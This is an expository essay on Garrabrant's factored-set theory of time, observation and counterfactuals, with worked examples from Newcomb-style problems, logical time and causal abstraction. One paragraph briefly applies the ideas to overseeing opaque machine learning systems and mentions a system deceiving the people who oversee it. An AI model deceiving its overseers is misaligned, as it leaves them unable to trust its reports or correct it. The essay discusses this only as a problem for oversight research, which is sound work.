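Suppose a driver always drives through green lights but has to choose whether to stop at red ones. The factors are the color of the light, L, and her choice about red lights, A. W records whether she drives through a green light, waits at a red one or runs a red one. Her choice and the color share no factors. If the light is green, W has only one possible value, so its history is empty and can't overlap with her choice's history. She therefore observes that the light is red.

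Garrabrant takes a harder case from Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006), a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see the contents of both boxes. As *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* describes it, one box contains $1,000 and the other contains either $1 million or nothing. The predictor puts the $1 million in the second box only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind after seeing the million.

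A small model needs two factors: A, what the agent would do on seeing a full box, and N, whether the predictor is right. Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time and that an agent who finds the box empty takes the $1,000.

| Agent's plan on seeing a full box | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| take only the million | box full, agent gets $1,000,000 | box empty, agent gets $1,000 |
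| take both boxes | box empty, agent gets $1,000 | box full, agent gets $1,001,000 |

Whether the box is full depends on both factors, so its history includes A. By Garrabrant's definition, the agent doesn't observe that the box is full, even though it can see the money. An agent that assumes the box is full will take both boxes to gain an extra $1,000. But the plan of taking both averages only $11,000, while the plan of taking just the million averages $990,010.

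Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a case in which the agent can't influence the event it sees. Omega, which is completely honest, has tossed a fair coin that landed tails and now asks the agent for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicted that the agent would pay on tails. The agent learns all this after the toss, so it can't sign a contract in advance that would force it to pay.

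The factors are the coin (C) and whether the agent pays when asked (A). They are independent, but if the coin lands heads, A determines whether the agent gets $10,000. The agent therefore doesn't observe that the coin landed tails. If it assumes tails, paying loses $100. A policy of paying gains an average of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

| Event E | History of the choice | History of whether E happens | History of W if E doesn't happen | Does the agent observe E? |
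| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the light is red | {A} | {L} | empty | yes |
| the box is full | {A} | {A, N} | empty | no |
| the coin landed tails | {A} | {C} | {A} | no |

In the comments on Nesov's post, one reader argued for paying by imagining that the coin had landed heads and Omega had withheld the money because the agent would have refused to pay on tails. The agent would then wish it were the sort of agent that pays, and since heads and tails were equally likely, it should be that sort of agent now. Another reader replied that the coin has already landed, so handing over $100 can't make the $10,000 any more likely.

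A third reader invented "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If an agent meets No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%.

The definition of observation shows that an agent who assumes tails is ignoring worlds that its choice affects, but it doesn't settle whether the agent should pay. Even this result depends on W. If an agent doesn't care what happens in the worlds where the coin lands heads, its W doesn't distinguish between those worlds, so it does observe tails, and refusing is best by its own standards. Under this definition, the dispute over paying is about whether the agent should still care about an outcome that it knows didn't happen.

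### Observing a variable

A driver normally has plans for both red and green lights. Let R be her plan for red, G her plan for green, and A the two together. A doesn't observe that the light is red, because if the light is green, G affects whether she drives on.

Garrabrant defines observation by dividing the agent's choice, A, into parts. A observes a variable X if A is independent of X and has one part for each value of X, and each part is independent of W whenever X has a different value. Suppose R is the driver's choice for a red light and G is the choice for a green one. The driver observes the color because R makes no difference to W when the light is green, and G makes no difference when it is red. Garrabrant thinks of the parts as subagents that each observe one value. Similarly, an agent in a Cartesian frame observes an event if it can follow one option when the event happens and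 another when it doesn't.

A driver who can't see the light makes a single choice, D, to stop or drive on whatever the color. D is independent of the color, but it can't be divided into a part for red and a part for green. Because D has only two values, its only simpler parts are constants, so one of the two parts would have to be D itself. But D affects what happens at lights of either color, so this driver doesn't observe the color.

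Under this definition, even rare errors can prevent an agent from observing a fact. Suppose a driver has separate plans for red and green lights but mistakes one color for the other 1% of the time. Her plan for red, R, then sometimes matters when the light is green, because she may think it is red. She therefore doesn't observe the color of the light. She still observes the color she thinks she sees, because her plans don't affect it and R has no effect when she thinks the light is green.

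### Changing one fact

Considering an alternative also requires deciding what to leave unchanged. In the discussion of Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), a reader asked why the five-and-ten problem is hard, since people have no trouble choosing $10 over $5. Demski asked him to suppose he knew he would take the $10, and then to imagine taking the $5. This is easy for someone who thinks only about the external consequences, but someone who also thinks about himself knows he wouldn't take the $5, and might conclude that he would have to be blind to do so. That prediction about the $5 does no harm, but an equally absurd prediction about the $10 leads the agent that reasons by proofs to take the $5.

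Factored sets offer a way to specify what an intervention leaves unchanged. Garrabrant interprets the chimera function χ(C, s, t) as surgery on the world t that gives the factors in C the values they have in s. He told AXRP that a factored set can be seen as a theory of intervention, because each world is a list of values and one can change a value without changing the others.

In the two-bit example, the factors are the left bit, X, and whether the bits match, V. Suppose the actual world is 00, and someone asks what would have happened if the left bit had been 1. The left bit is 1 in worlds 10 and 11. Copying X from either world and keeping V from 00 gives 11, so the question has one answer.

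Suppose we ask what would have happened if the right bit, Y, had been 1. The history of Y is {X, V}, so the surgery copies both factors from a world in which Y is 1. Copying from 01 gives 01, where the left bit is still 0 but the bits no longer match. Copying from 11 gives 11, where the bits still match but the left bit has changed. Y is 1 in both worlds, so the question is ambiguous between them.

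Garrabrant calls a variable counterfactable if its value determines the value of every factor in its history. X is counterfactable because the only factor in its history is X itself. Y isn't, because knowing that Y is 1 doesn't determine either X or V.

Few variables are counterfactable. Of the fifteen partitions of the four worlds, only X, V, the complete number and the constant are. In general, each subset of the factors gives exactly one counterfactable variable, so a factored set with n factors has 2ⁿ of them. The small thermometer has three factors, so 8 of its 4,140 partitions are counterfactable.

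### Changes whose details don't matter

People often ask what would happen if a gas were hotter without specifying which particles would speed up. Garrabrant's weaker definition allows for such questions. X is counterfactable relative to W if, once X is known, the factors in X's history give no further information about W. Statisticians say that X "screens off" its history from W.

In the small thermometer, coins A and B stand for the energies of two particles, their mean stands for the temperature, and the mean plus the noise N stands for the reading. Suppose both coins are 0 and N is 1, so the reading is 1. If the mean had been ½, one of the coins would have been 1, but it could have been either. The reading would have been 1½ in both cases, so the mean is counterfactable relative to the reading, although it isn't counterfactable in the strict sense. It also isn't counterfactable relative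 to A, because A could have been 0 or 1.

Asking what would happen if a gas were hotter can thus have a definite answer about the thermometer reading but not about a particular particle. Garrabrant thinks some counterfactuals seem unclear because the fact being changed isn't detailed enough to determine all the effects of changing it.

### Options that lack detail

In 2022, Garrabrant extended the definition from variables to single events. An event is counterfactable relative to W if, once the event is known to have happened, the history of whether it happens gives no further information about W. One value of a variable can pass this test while another fails. For example, "both bits are 1" fixes X and V, so it is counterfactable relative to everything, but "at least one bit is 0" can fail because it leaves three possible worlds.

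Garrabrant proposes that someone who wants to imagine an event that isn't counterfactable add detail to it until it is. The more detailed event should come no later than the original, so that it fills in only factors the original already depended on. In his example, a person knows what would happen if they did X and what would happen if they did Y, but gets confused about what would happen if they did "X or Y". He compares this to an image with a lower resolution than the monitor, which has no single best way to fill the screen.

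Two standard theories of rational choice add the detail in different ways. Evidential decision theory evaluates an option by what one should expect on learning that the agent had taken it. Causal decision theory evaluates it by what would happen if someone intervened to make the agent take it. The drug trial shows the difference, although recovery is an outcome, not a choice. The factors are whether a patient receives the drug (X), whether the patient would recover without it (Y₀) and whether the patient would recover with it (Y₁).

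Suppose an untreated patient didn't recover, and we ask what would have been different if the patient had recovered. The evidential method draws new values for all three factors at random from the patients who recovered. Of all patients, 35% are treated and recover and 10% recover untreated, so there is a 78% chance that the imagined patient received the drug. The causal method sets both Y₀ and Y₁ to "recovers" and leaves X alone, so the patient recovers without treatment. An intervention in a causal graph gives the same result.

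Garrabrant shows that for agents that choose a complete plan before observing anything, evidential and causal decision theory recommend the same choice if every option is counterfactable. He thinks the two theories disagree because they fill in missing details differently, and that both do it badly.

Garrabrant gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma against someone with a similar mind. The agent shares part of its reasoning with the opponent, and the rest is its own. If the agent imagines defecting because the shared part went differently, the opponent's choice may change too, but it stays the same if only the agent's own part went differently. Garrabrant thinks the right counterfactual lies somewhere between the two theories, depending on how the agent actually reasons, but he gives no method for finding it.

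A reader objected that almost everything on Earth can influence a real event, so a counterfactable event would have to describe nearly the whole world. For example, imagining a snowstorm in Vermont last night causes problems if the previous day's weather stays the same. Garrabrant replied that an agent can often take much of the past as given. Prisoners in separate cells can hold fixed everything that happened before they were separated, which makes the relevant histories much smaller. He added that a coarser description of the world helps, and that events could be counterfactable to different degrees. The last suggestion would need a measure of how nearly an event screens off its history, which the definition doesn't provide.

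Garrabrant also applied the idea to overseeing opaque machine learning systems. A system's output would be a good summary of its reasoning if, once people understood the output, the reasoning contained no further information about anything they cared about. A reader pointed out that a record of every step of the computation would contain all that information, but people still wouldn't know which steps showed that the system was deceiving them. Garrabrant agreed and said that people's understanding of the output is what matters.

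### How much depends on the factors

Someone who would take both boxes in transparent Newcomb could object to the choice of factors. The contents of the box are settled before the agent acts, so they might use the contents and the agent's plan as the two factors. The plan would then be independent of the contents, and the agent would observe that the box is full. Whether the prediction was right would be a variable derived from the two factors.

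Data on many agents could count against this model. If half of all agents plan to leave the $1,000 and their plans are independent of the contents, the predictor can be right only half the time. A record of 99% accuracy would rule out the model.

But a defender of taking both boxes can accept the record and say that something else, such as the agent's character, influences both the plan and the prediction. That wouldn't help in a factored set, because the plan and the contents would still share a factor. Garrabrant describes independence between A and E as the choice being unable to affect the event. Structural independence is a stronger requirement because it also rules out common causes.

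The same problem can arise at the traffic light. Suppose the time of day affects both how often the light is red and how inclined the driver is to stop. Her choice and the color now share a factor, so she doesn't count as observing the light, even though her choice has no effect on it. In a causal graph, intervening on her choice would cut the arrow from the time of day to her choice and leave the color unchanged. In a factored set, the modeler can get this result by treating the time as already known or by representing only the part of her choice that doesn't depend on the time.

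Causal graphs and factored sets also differ in which worlds a change can lead to. The chimera function always produces a world already in the set, so it can't represent a change that breaks a law holding in every world in the set, such as cutting down the sides of the bathtub so that it overflows. Even if the change breaks no laws, someone who asks what would happen if the water were deeper has to decide whether to imagine more inflow, a smaller drain or weaker gravity. Of these, only more inflow increases the outflow.

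In the discussion of *Decision Theory*, a reader suggested solving the five-and-ten problem by giving every action an infinitesimal probability, so that the agent never has to divide by zero. Garrabrant objected that this tacitly assumes a boundary between agent and environment, because it amounts to giving the agent private random bits and promising that they don't affect the rest of the world. An agent with such bits already has a causal counterfactual, because it can consider what happens when the bits make it act differently.

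He illustrated the problem with twins who run the same program. Each takes $5 or $10, and both get nothing if their choices differ. A factored set doesn't remove the problem. If each twin's choice is a separate factor and both take $5, changing one choice to $10 leaves them with nothing. If a single factor determines both choices, changing it to $10 gives each of them $10. The single factor is the better model because the twins run the same program, but the modeler has to know that they do before choosing the factors.

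Garrabrant also suggests treating independence as an assumption that an agent makes to reach a decision. An agent looking at a coin that landed heads might assume that its choice doesn't matter in the worlds where the coin landed tails, even if this is only approximately true. A similar assumption is nearly harmless for the driver who sometimes misreads the light. But when Omega asks someone for $100, assuming that the choice matters only in the actual outcome costs that person an average of $4,950, calculated before the toss.

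## Can the loops between prediction and decision be removed?

Garrabrant hopes to remove the loops between prediction and decision by treating an agent's model of its action's effects as a coarser version of those effects. The model can then come before the decision, which comes before the full effects. He says factored sets may provide the tools for this, but he doesn't work through an example.

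### Three nested histories

A move in Go can serve as an example. Suppose a player is fighting over a corner of the board, and three factors determine what happens:

- P, whether the player's position in the corner is strong or weak;
- Q, which of two equally good moves the player happens to prefer;
- R, which of two replies the opponent makes.

A strong position wins the corner whatever happens next, and a weak one loses it. The player can see which it is, attacks from a strong position and defends a weak one. There are two ways to attack and two ways to defend, and Q decides between them. Let M be whether the player wins the corner, A the player's move, and F the final arrangement of the stones, which reveals both the move and the reply. Then

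H(M) = {P} ⊂ H(A) = {P, Q} ⊂ H(F) = {P, Q, R}.

The player's forecast about the corner is always right, so it carries the same information as the result. The factored set therefore treats the two as a single variable, M. M is strictly before A, and A is strictly before F, so the factored set doesn't have the cycle that Filan found in the causal graph.

Garrabrant told AXRP that if he had to draw this as a graph, he would run the arrow from the coarse model to what actually happens, or at least use an undirected link to show that the two are logically connected.

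M is coarser than F, so it comes before F, but A does not have to fall between them. If the player ignored the corner and let Q alone pick the move, the history of A would be {Q}, and M would not be before A.

### What the decision can no longer change

If a coarse outcome comes before a decision, the factors in the decision's history but not the outcome's have no influence on the outcome. Garrabrant doesn't discuss this, but it follows from his definitions, because changing factors outside a variable's history never changes the variable. Q is outside the history of M, so a different Q gives a different move but the same result in the corner. Only a change in P would alter both the move and the result, and P is the strength of the position, which the player can't choose at this point.

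The proposal therefore suits features of the future that the agent takes as given while deciding something else. But most decisions are about the coarse outcome itself. Suppose a driver wants to arrive on time and can take either of two roads, each of which may be clear or jammed. She hears a traffic report about the first road, takes it if it is clear, and otherwise takes the second. Let J₁ and J₂ be the states of the roads. Her decision has the history {J₁}. Whether she arrives on time has the history {J₁, J₂}, because the second road matters when the first is jammed. Her decision is therefore strictly before her arrival, even if the arrival is described only as on time or late. It has to be in this order for her decision to affect whether she arrives on time.

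She learns from the report what would happen if she took the first road. The report isn't a coarse version of her arrival, since someone who knows only that she arrived on time can't tell whether the first road was clear. This kind of deliberation compares what would happen under each option. It contains no loop, because the state of a road doesn't depend on whether she takes it.

The report could also be wrong, with a further factor, N, determining whether it is. The report and her decision then both have the history {J₁, N}, and her arrival has the history {J₁, J₂, N}. The report still comes before the arrival, but only because she acts on it. If she ignores the report and always takes the first road, her arrival depends on J₁ alone, and the report no longer comes before it. This fits Garrabrant's remark on AXRP that a noisy approximation of the future doesn't really get an arrow to what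 happens.

In Newcomb's problem, the coarse action is the number of boxes the agent takes, and the full action includes details such as which hand it uses. Suppose one factor, D, determines the number and another determines the hand. A perfect prediction and the contents of the boxes then each have the history {D}, while the full action's history contains both factors. The agent controls the contents only if D counts as its decision. If its decision includes only what is not yet determined when Omega has filled the boxes, it can choose only which hand to use. Garrabrant's paper gives no decision rule that would determine which of these definitions of its decision the agent should use.

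### Does anything come from the future?

Feedback is another reason people draw loops. In *Saving Time* (MIRI), Garrabrant observes that a cyclic diagram of a feedback system flattens a larger diagram with an extra dimension for time. For example, a graph of a thermostat with one node for the room's temperature and one for the heater needs arrows in both directions, but using separate variables for each hour removes the cycle. Let W₀ be the temperature at the start, and let W₁ and W₂ be everything outside the thermostat's control in the first and second hours, such as the weather.

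| Variable | History |
| --- | --- |
| heater in the first hour | {W₀} |
| temperature after one hour | {W₀, W₁} |
| heater in the second hour | {W₀, W₁} |
| temperature after two hours | {W₀, W₁, W₂} |

A reader used the same device to object to the slogan that agency is time travel. A thermostat turns on the heat because the room is cold now, not because of its future temperature. If somebody leaves a window open, the heater runs even though the room may never reach the temperature on the dial. In this reader's view, agents that think ahead are no different, because they too act on what they already know.

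The table is consistent with the objection. An open window belongs to W₁, which is in the history of the later temperature but not of the heater during the first hour.

Another reader replied that an agent predicting a future it can influence must account for its own actions, which depend on the prediction. For example, someone who expects a ball to hit them in the face raises a hand, and the ball doesn't hit them. "I will catch it" is a better forecast because it remains true when the person acts on it. The objector answered that a person can consider catching the ball, dodging it or letting it go past, and that searching for a stable forecast is an unnecessary step. The other reader doubted that people list their options this way, and suggested that they work forward from possible actions and backward from possible outcomes until the two meet.

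That is a disagreement about psychology, and neither account requires anything to travel back from the future. The objection refutes the slogan taken literally, but not Garrabrant's proposal, which also puts the agent's model before the decision and the decision before its effects. The reply does identify a real difficulty, which is that some forecasts change the events they predict.

### Forecasts that defeat or fulfill themselves

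Suppose a machine shows someone an accurate prediction of whether they will press a button, and they always do the opposite of what it predicts. An accurate prediction must match the action, but the person's rule makes them differ. No world satisfies both conditions, so there is no set of worlds to factor. The machine could still predict something the person doesn't resist, such as which finger they would use. That removes the loop, but the machine no longer predicts whether they will press the button.

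Ismael argues in *The Open Universe* that this kind of self-reference, together with the thermodynamic direction of time, makes the future unstable as something an embedded agent could know. Ismael (2024), in *Author Response to Commentaries*, gives the example of asking a computer whether the answer it is about to display is "no". Whichever answer it displays is wrong. Ismael also describes a person who lets some air out of a bicycle tire while attaching a pressure gauge. The gauge gives the wrong reading, but the tire had a definite pressure beforehand, whereas the computer's question has no correct yes-or-no answer.

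If the person always does what the machine predicts, there are two consistent worlds, one in which they press the button and one in which they don't. A factored set can represent both with a single factor. The prediction and the action then carry the same information, so each is before the other, but neither is strictly before. This removes the loop from the model, but it doesn't explain why one outcome came about and not the other, which is what people usually want to know about a self-fulfilling prophecy.

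### An order that depends on what is known

Garrabrant also defines a conditional version of time, which might remove some loops. X is before Y given an event C if H(X | C) ⊆ H(Y | C).

For example, suppose Alice and Bob are at a restaurant, and a coin toss decides who orders first. Whoever goes first orders wine if they want it. The other person orders wine only if they want it and the first person has ordered it. The factors are the coin and what each of them wants.

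| Known fact | History of Alice's order | History of Bob's order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | {coin, Alice's wish, Bob's wish} | {coin, Alice's wish, Bob's wish} |
| Alice orders first | {Alice's wish} | {Alice's wish, Bob's wish} |
| Bob orders first | {Alice's wish, Bob's wish} | {Bob's wish} |

Before the toss, each order can influence the other, so a graph of them would need arrows both ways. Once the result of the toss is known, one order comes strictly before the other. Garrabrant suggests using conditional time in situations like this, where time seems to run in different directions under different assumptions or at different levels of description.

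He considers it plausible that the notion has important philosophical meaning, but he isn't sure. Part of the difficulty is that the definition accepts any event, including the result whose place in the order is in question. In the two-bit example with factors X and V, X is strictly before Y. Suppose someone learns that Y is 0. Y now has only one possible value, so its history is empty. X can still be 0 or 1, and each value goes with a different value of V, so the history of X is {X, V}. Learning Y has therefore reversed the order, putting Y strictly before X even though Y depends on X.

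The mathematics is sound. The theorem that defines order through independence carries over, because a variable made of all the factors outside H(Y | C) is independent of Y given C, and that variable is independent of X only if X is before Y given C. But the definition gives no reason to count "Alice orders first" as a suitable condition for talking about time and "Y is 0" as an unsuitable one.

### Reasoning about a copy of oneself

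Conditional time doesn't help with the two FairBots, programs that each cooperate if they can prove the other will. Garrabrant hopes that an abstract proof of cooperation comes before the programs run. But both programs are deterministic, and the proof exists in every logically possible world. Whether the proof exists, whether each program cooperates, and every step of both computations are therefore constants with empty histories, so each is before all the others but none is strictly before another. A model can put the proof strictly first only if it includes worlds where mathematical facts are different.

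Logical time is an attempt to order facts by which ones depend on which. Suppose an agent is about to play a prisoner's dilemma once, against a copy of itself. To decide what to do, it works out how the game would go if both copies had less time to think. Its choice depends on the result of that shorter game, so the shorter game comes earlier in logical time, even if nobody ever plays it. Similarly, when a chess player imagines moving a bishop, sees that it leads to defeat and moves another piece, the imagined game comes before the real one, as Demski explains in *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (2018).

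The title refers to treating the shorter game as an earlier round. The agent can then follow tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games that repeats the other player's previous move, and the two copies of the agent can cooperate even though they meet only once. Demski warns that almost any pattern of play can be stable in repeated games, including one in which both players nearly always defect.

Agents that try to predict each other compete to be later in logical time, but being later isn't always an advantage. In the game of chicken, where two drivers head toward each other and the one who swerves loses, a driver who visibly commits to going straight can force the other, who predicts this, to swerve. Traditional game theory assumes that each player responds correctly to the other, which in effect places each after the other. Demski leaves open whether logical time can really contain such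 loops or whether they are a flaw in the theory.

Logical order also matters for updateless decision theory, under which an agent should follow the plan it would have chosen before learning about its situation. When Omega asks for $100 after a coin toss, "before" can mean before the toss. But if Omega uses a distant digit of π instead, the digit was never undecided, so the theory needs another sense in which the agent's plan comes before it.

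One way to make logical time more definite is to order facts by the length of their proofs. Demski describes how a loop can reappear under this ordering. A predictor that uses a stronger logic may have a short proof of what an agent will do, while the agent, using a weaker logic, needs a long one. The agent places the prediction before its own action, so it concludes that it can't influence the predictor. Agents that act as though they control the predictor can get better results.

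Demski argues that a predictor with less computing time than the agent it predicts has to give up some accuracy, because only running the whole computation guarantees the right answer. The agent therefore always adds a little information to the prediction. This resembles Garrabrant's idea of a coarse version followed by a detailed one, except that an early prediction can be wrong, while a coarser variable can never disagree with a finer one.

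### Can probabilities reveal a logical order?

Demski offers logical time as an aid to intuition and wants it formalized only through a theory of which logical facts cause which. Such a theory needs probabilities for mathematical statements. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016, assigns probabilities to statements before it has proved or refuted them, and revises the probabilities as it computes. They act like market prices, chosen so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited loss.

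Garrabrant says that using Pearl's methods to infer causes from these probabilities was one of the first applications he and his colleagues considered. If this had worked, logical time could have been derived from independence among the probabilities, which would have indicated which facts come first, just as it put X before Y in the two-bit data. Garrabrant now believes the approach was bound to fail because so many logical statements determine one another. For example, anyone who knows whether each of two digits of π is even also knows whether both are even and whether they have the same parity.

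Factored sets can handle statements that determine one another, but fair coins still cause problems. Someone who hasn't computed two distant digits of π has no reason to favor even or odd for either, so these digits cause the same problems.

Slightly uneven probabilities help only in principle. Let X be the parity of the first digit, Y the parity of the second, and V whether the parities match. Suppose the current probabilities are 50.1% that the first digit is even and 50.2% that the parities match, with X and V exactly independent. Then the second digit has a 50.2% chance of being even if the first is even and a 49.8% chance if it is odd. To conclude that X is before Y, a reasoner would have to rely on a difference of 0.4 percentage points between probabilities that further computation will change.

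Filan pointed out in the AXRP interview that dismissing special probabilities as rare coincidences is awkward when the reasoner is a computer. There are only countably many computations but uncountably many real numbers, so every probability a computer could assign belongs to a set small enough to be dismissed in this way.

Garrabrant suggested adding symmetries to a factored set as a remedy. These are swaps that must leave the probabilities unchanged. For strings of five bits, allowing any two positions to be swapped gives all five bits the same bias. Allowing 0 and 1 to be swapped as well makes every bit fair. He didn't expect the theorem linking structural and statistical independence to hold in its present form, and he didn't know how inference would work. But he thought he was more likely to pursue this extension than the others he listed, because it might help with embedded agents.

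Symmetry would not be enough to order the two digits. If both factors allow their values to be swapped, all four combinations must be equally likely whichever two of X, Y and V are the factors, so we still can't tell from the probabilities which facts come first.

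## How do other frameworks represent agents and levels of description?

A factored set includes every partition of its worlds as a variable, but it doesn't specify which variables are an agent's decisions or which few are worth using. Researchers have worked on both problems with other tools, some based on causal graphs and some on probabilities.

### Finding agents by experiment

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines an agent roughly as a system that would choose its actions differently if they had different effects. A company that sets prices to maximize profit would set different ones if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider.

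Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and otherwise on the left. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3.

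An ordinary causal graph of this game has an arrow from the mouse's choice to its position and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues give each of these three variables a "mechanism variable", which specifies how that variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism variable is the mouse's rule for choosing in the case of the choice, the chance of slipping in the case of the position, and the chance that the cheese is on the right in the case of getting the cheese.

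Changing a mechanism is different from changing a single outcome. Suppose the mouse plays many times and learns from earlier games. If an experimenter moves the cheese once, after the mouse has learned the game, the mouse can't adapt. If the experimenter changes where the cheese usually is, the mouse can learn a new rule. Reversing either percentage has these effects on the best choice:

| Effect of the ice | Cheese usually on the right | Cheese usually on the left |
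| --- | --- | --- |
| mouse usually goes where it chose | right | left |
| mouse usually goes the other way | left | right |

The graph therefore has arrows from the other two mechanisms to the mouse's rule. To find out what the mouse wants, the experimenter makes two further checks on each arrow. The rule must still respond after the experimenter stops the supposed goal from affecting anything else, and it must stop responding once the mouse's choice has no effects. Getting the cheese passes both checks. The mouse's position fails, because the mouse ignores changes in the ice once its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. The second check also excludes indicators. A lamp wired to light up whenever going right is the better choice responds to the ice and the cheese, but it would keep responding even if its light had no effect on anything.

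Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithm correctly identifies every decision and goal, but only under strong assumptions. Agents must choose optimally after every change and break ties consistently, experimenters must be able to impose any rule on any variable, and only decisions may pass the checks. If these assumptions fail, the algorithm can wrongly label other variables as decisions. Still, the definition rules out cases like Shah's atmosphere, which would trap just as much sunlight if the ice sheets responded differently to heat.

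### How the choice of variables affects the verdict

Suppose someone replaces a room's heater with a device that cools. An installed thermostat would still switch the device on when the room is cold, so Kenton and colleagues don't count the thermostat alone as an agent. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it, because designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, they count the training process as an agent because training in a different environment would produce a different policy. The trained policy usually isn't an agent, because it no longer changes.

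Whether a device adapts like an agent can depend on which inputs the model includes. For example, a thermostat might test the heater on installation and reverse its own switch if the room gets colder. If the model treats temperature as the switch's only input, the thermostat's rule depends on what the heater does, so the thermostat adapts like an agent. If the model also includes the test result as an input, one fixed rule covers heaters that warm the room and heaters that cool it, so the thermostat does not adapt.

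Leaving out a variable can also hide a goal. If the model of the mouse's game doesn't include whether the mouse gets the cheese, the mouse's position affects nothing else in the model. The position then passes both checks, and the mouse seems to care about its position as an end in itself.

Kenton and colleagues think their definition closely matches Garrabrant's idea that agency is time travel, because arrows run from the mechanisms of later events to the mouse's rule. But the way an event depends on a choice is different from the event itself. In a factored set of the game, the settings of the ice and the cheese can be two factors, with further factors determining the slips. The mouse's rule then has the history {ice, cheese}. The mouse's position has both of these in its history along with the factors for the slips, so the rule is strictly before the position and there is no loop. Like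 these settings, the driver's traffic report described what an option would lead to.

However, this factored set can't distinguish the mouse's rule from the lamp, because they carry the same information and so count as one variable. Telling them apart requires an experiment that cuts off their effects.

### Matching a coarse causal model to a detailed one

An agent smaller than its world can't keep track of every particle, so it needs to know when a coarser model will give the right answers. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) starts with a detailed causal model, a coarse one, and a function τ that maps each detailed state to a coarse state. Every coarse state must correspond to at least one detailed state.

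The function τ also determines which interventions match. Setting some detailed variables matches setting a coarse variable to a value if the detailed states that remain possible translate into exactly the coarse states with that value. The coarse model is a "τ-abstraction" if two procedures always give the same result, for every allowed intervention and all background conditions:

- intervene in the detailed model, then translate the outcome;
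- translate the background conditions and the intervention, then intervene in the coarse model.

In the small thermometer, the detailed model contains the coins A and B and the reading Z, while the coarse model contains only the coins' mean Y and the reading. Setting either coin to 0 and the other to 1 matches setting Y to ½, and the reading is then ½ + N, as the coarse model predicts. Setting A to 1 and leaving B alone matches no intervention on the coarse model, because the mean could be ½ or 1. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) describes changes like this as partial interventions on a coarse variable. Every intervention on the coarse model has a match in the detailed one, which makes the coarse model a "strong" τ-abstraction.

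Adding W, the noisy copy of coin B, to both models breaks their agreement. Setting A to 0 and B to 1 gives W a higher value than setting A to 1 and B to 0 does, but both interventions match setting the mean to ½, so no coarse model can agree with both. The modeler can restore agreement by limiting interventions on the coins to those that set both to 0 or both to 1. The coarse model is then still a τ-abstraction but not a strong one, because no allowed intervention sets the mean to ½. Beckers and Halpern use the same remedy in one of their examples.

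Garrabrant's weaker definition of "counterfactable" gives matching results here. The mean is counterfactable relative to the reading but not relative to W, because the individual coins still give information about W once the mean is known.

An earlier definition of abstraction, called an exact transformation, compared only the probabilities that the two models produce. According to *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024), this allowed the map between models to swap states that were equally likely, even if the swap made no causal sense. Beckers and Halpern avoid the problem by comparing the causal models directly, without probabilities.

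Garrabrant and colleagues want a single model to contain both levels. They suggest that causal abstraction uses separate models because no single graph can be a perfect map of variables that determine one another. The thermometer's factored set includes A, Y and Z as variables, so one can check directly that A is independent of Z given Y. Neither causal model includes all three, but both can represent someone forcing the reading Z to 2 while the mean Y is 0. The factored set can't, because Z = Y + N in all its worlds and N is never more than 1. Researchers have used causal abstraction to interpret neural networks, and Garrabrant and colleagues would like to use factored spaces for this too, but they haven't yet developed the idea.

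### Hidden variables that translate

Causal abstraction compares coarse variables that someone has already chosen. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) studies which hidden variables, or latents, an agent could choose and still be understood by others. Two agents can make identical predictions but explain them with entirely different latents.

An example from Kirchner's *Elementary Condensation* (2026) is small enough to check by hand. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then an independent, equally likely choice between two words on that topic, "cat" or "dog" for animals and "hammer" or "saw" for tools. The topic meets the two conditions for a natural latent:

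- Mediation: the words are independent of one another given the topic.
- Redundancy: any one of the words is enough to determine the topic.

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is that any variable that satisfies mediation determines every variable that satisfies redundancy. For two observed variables, the exact version has a short proof. Suppose L satisfies mediation, so the two variables are independent given L, and R satisfies redundancy, so it can be worked out from either variable alone. Then, given L, R as worked out from one variable is independent of R as worked out from the other. These two results are always equal, and only a constant is independent of a copy of itself, so R has just one possible value once L is known.

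Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of the first two words, and each uses a hidden variable that mediates between the two words. If Alice's variable is a natural latent, the theorem guarantees that it is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating variable he uses. Her variable must be a natural latent for this guarantee to hold, because Bob could use either word as his hidden variable. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of each word, which is the redundancy condition. If both use natural latents, each variable can be worked out from the other.

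The guarantee depends on Bob using a hidden variable that accounts for all the dependence between the words. He could make the same predictions without a hidden variable by guessing the second word directly from the first. Alice would then have nothing the theorem lets her translate.

Real examples usually meet the conditions only approximately. Any sizable part of a gas in equilibrium gives nearly the same estimate of the gas's temperature, and distant parts are nearly independent given the temperature, so Wentworth and Lorell expect temperature to be an approximate natural latent. They also work through an example where a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips the coin 1,000 times and records whether most flips were heads, then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch almost always reveals the majority in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of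 about 0.058 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. The theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines the first majority to within about 0.12 bits.

Many dependent variables have no useful natural latent. In the two-bit data from which Garrabrant's method inferred that X is strictly before Y, all four combinations occur, so only a constant can be worked out from each bit alone. A constant doesn't explain why the bits are dependent. Using X itself as the hidden variable satisfies mediation, but Y alone leaves about 0.65 of the 0.88 bits of information in X unknown.

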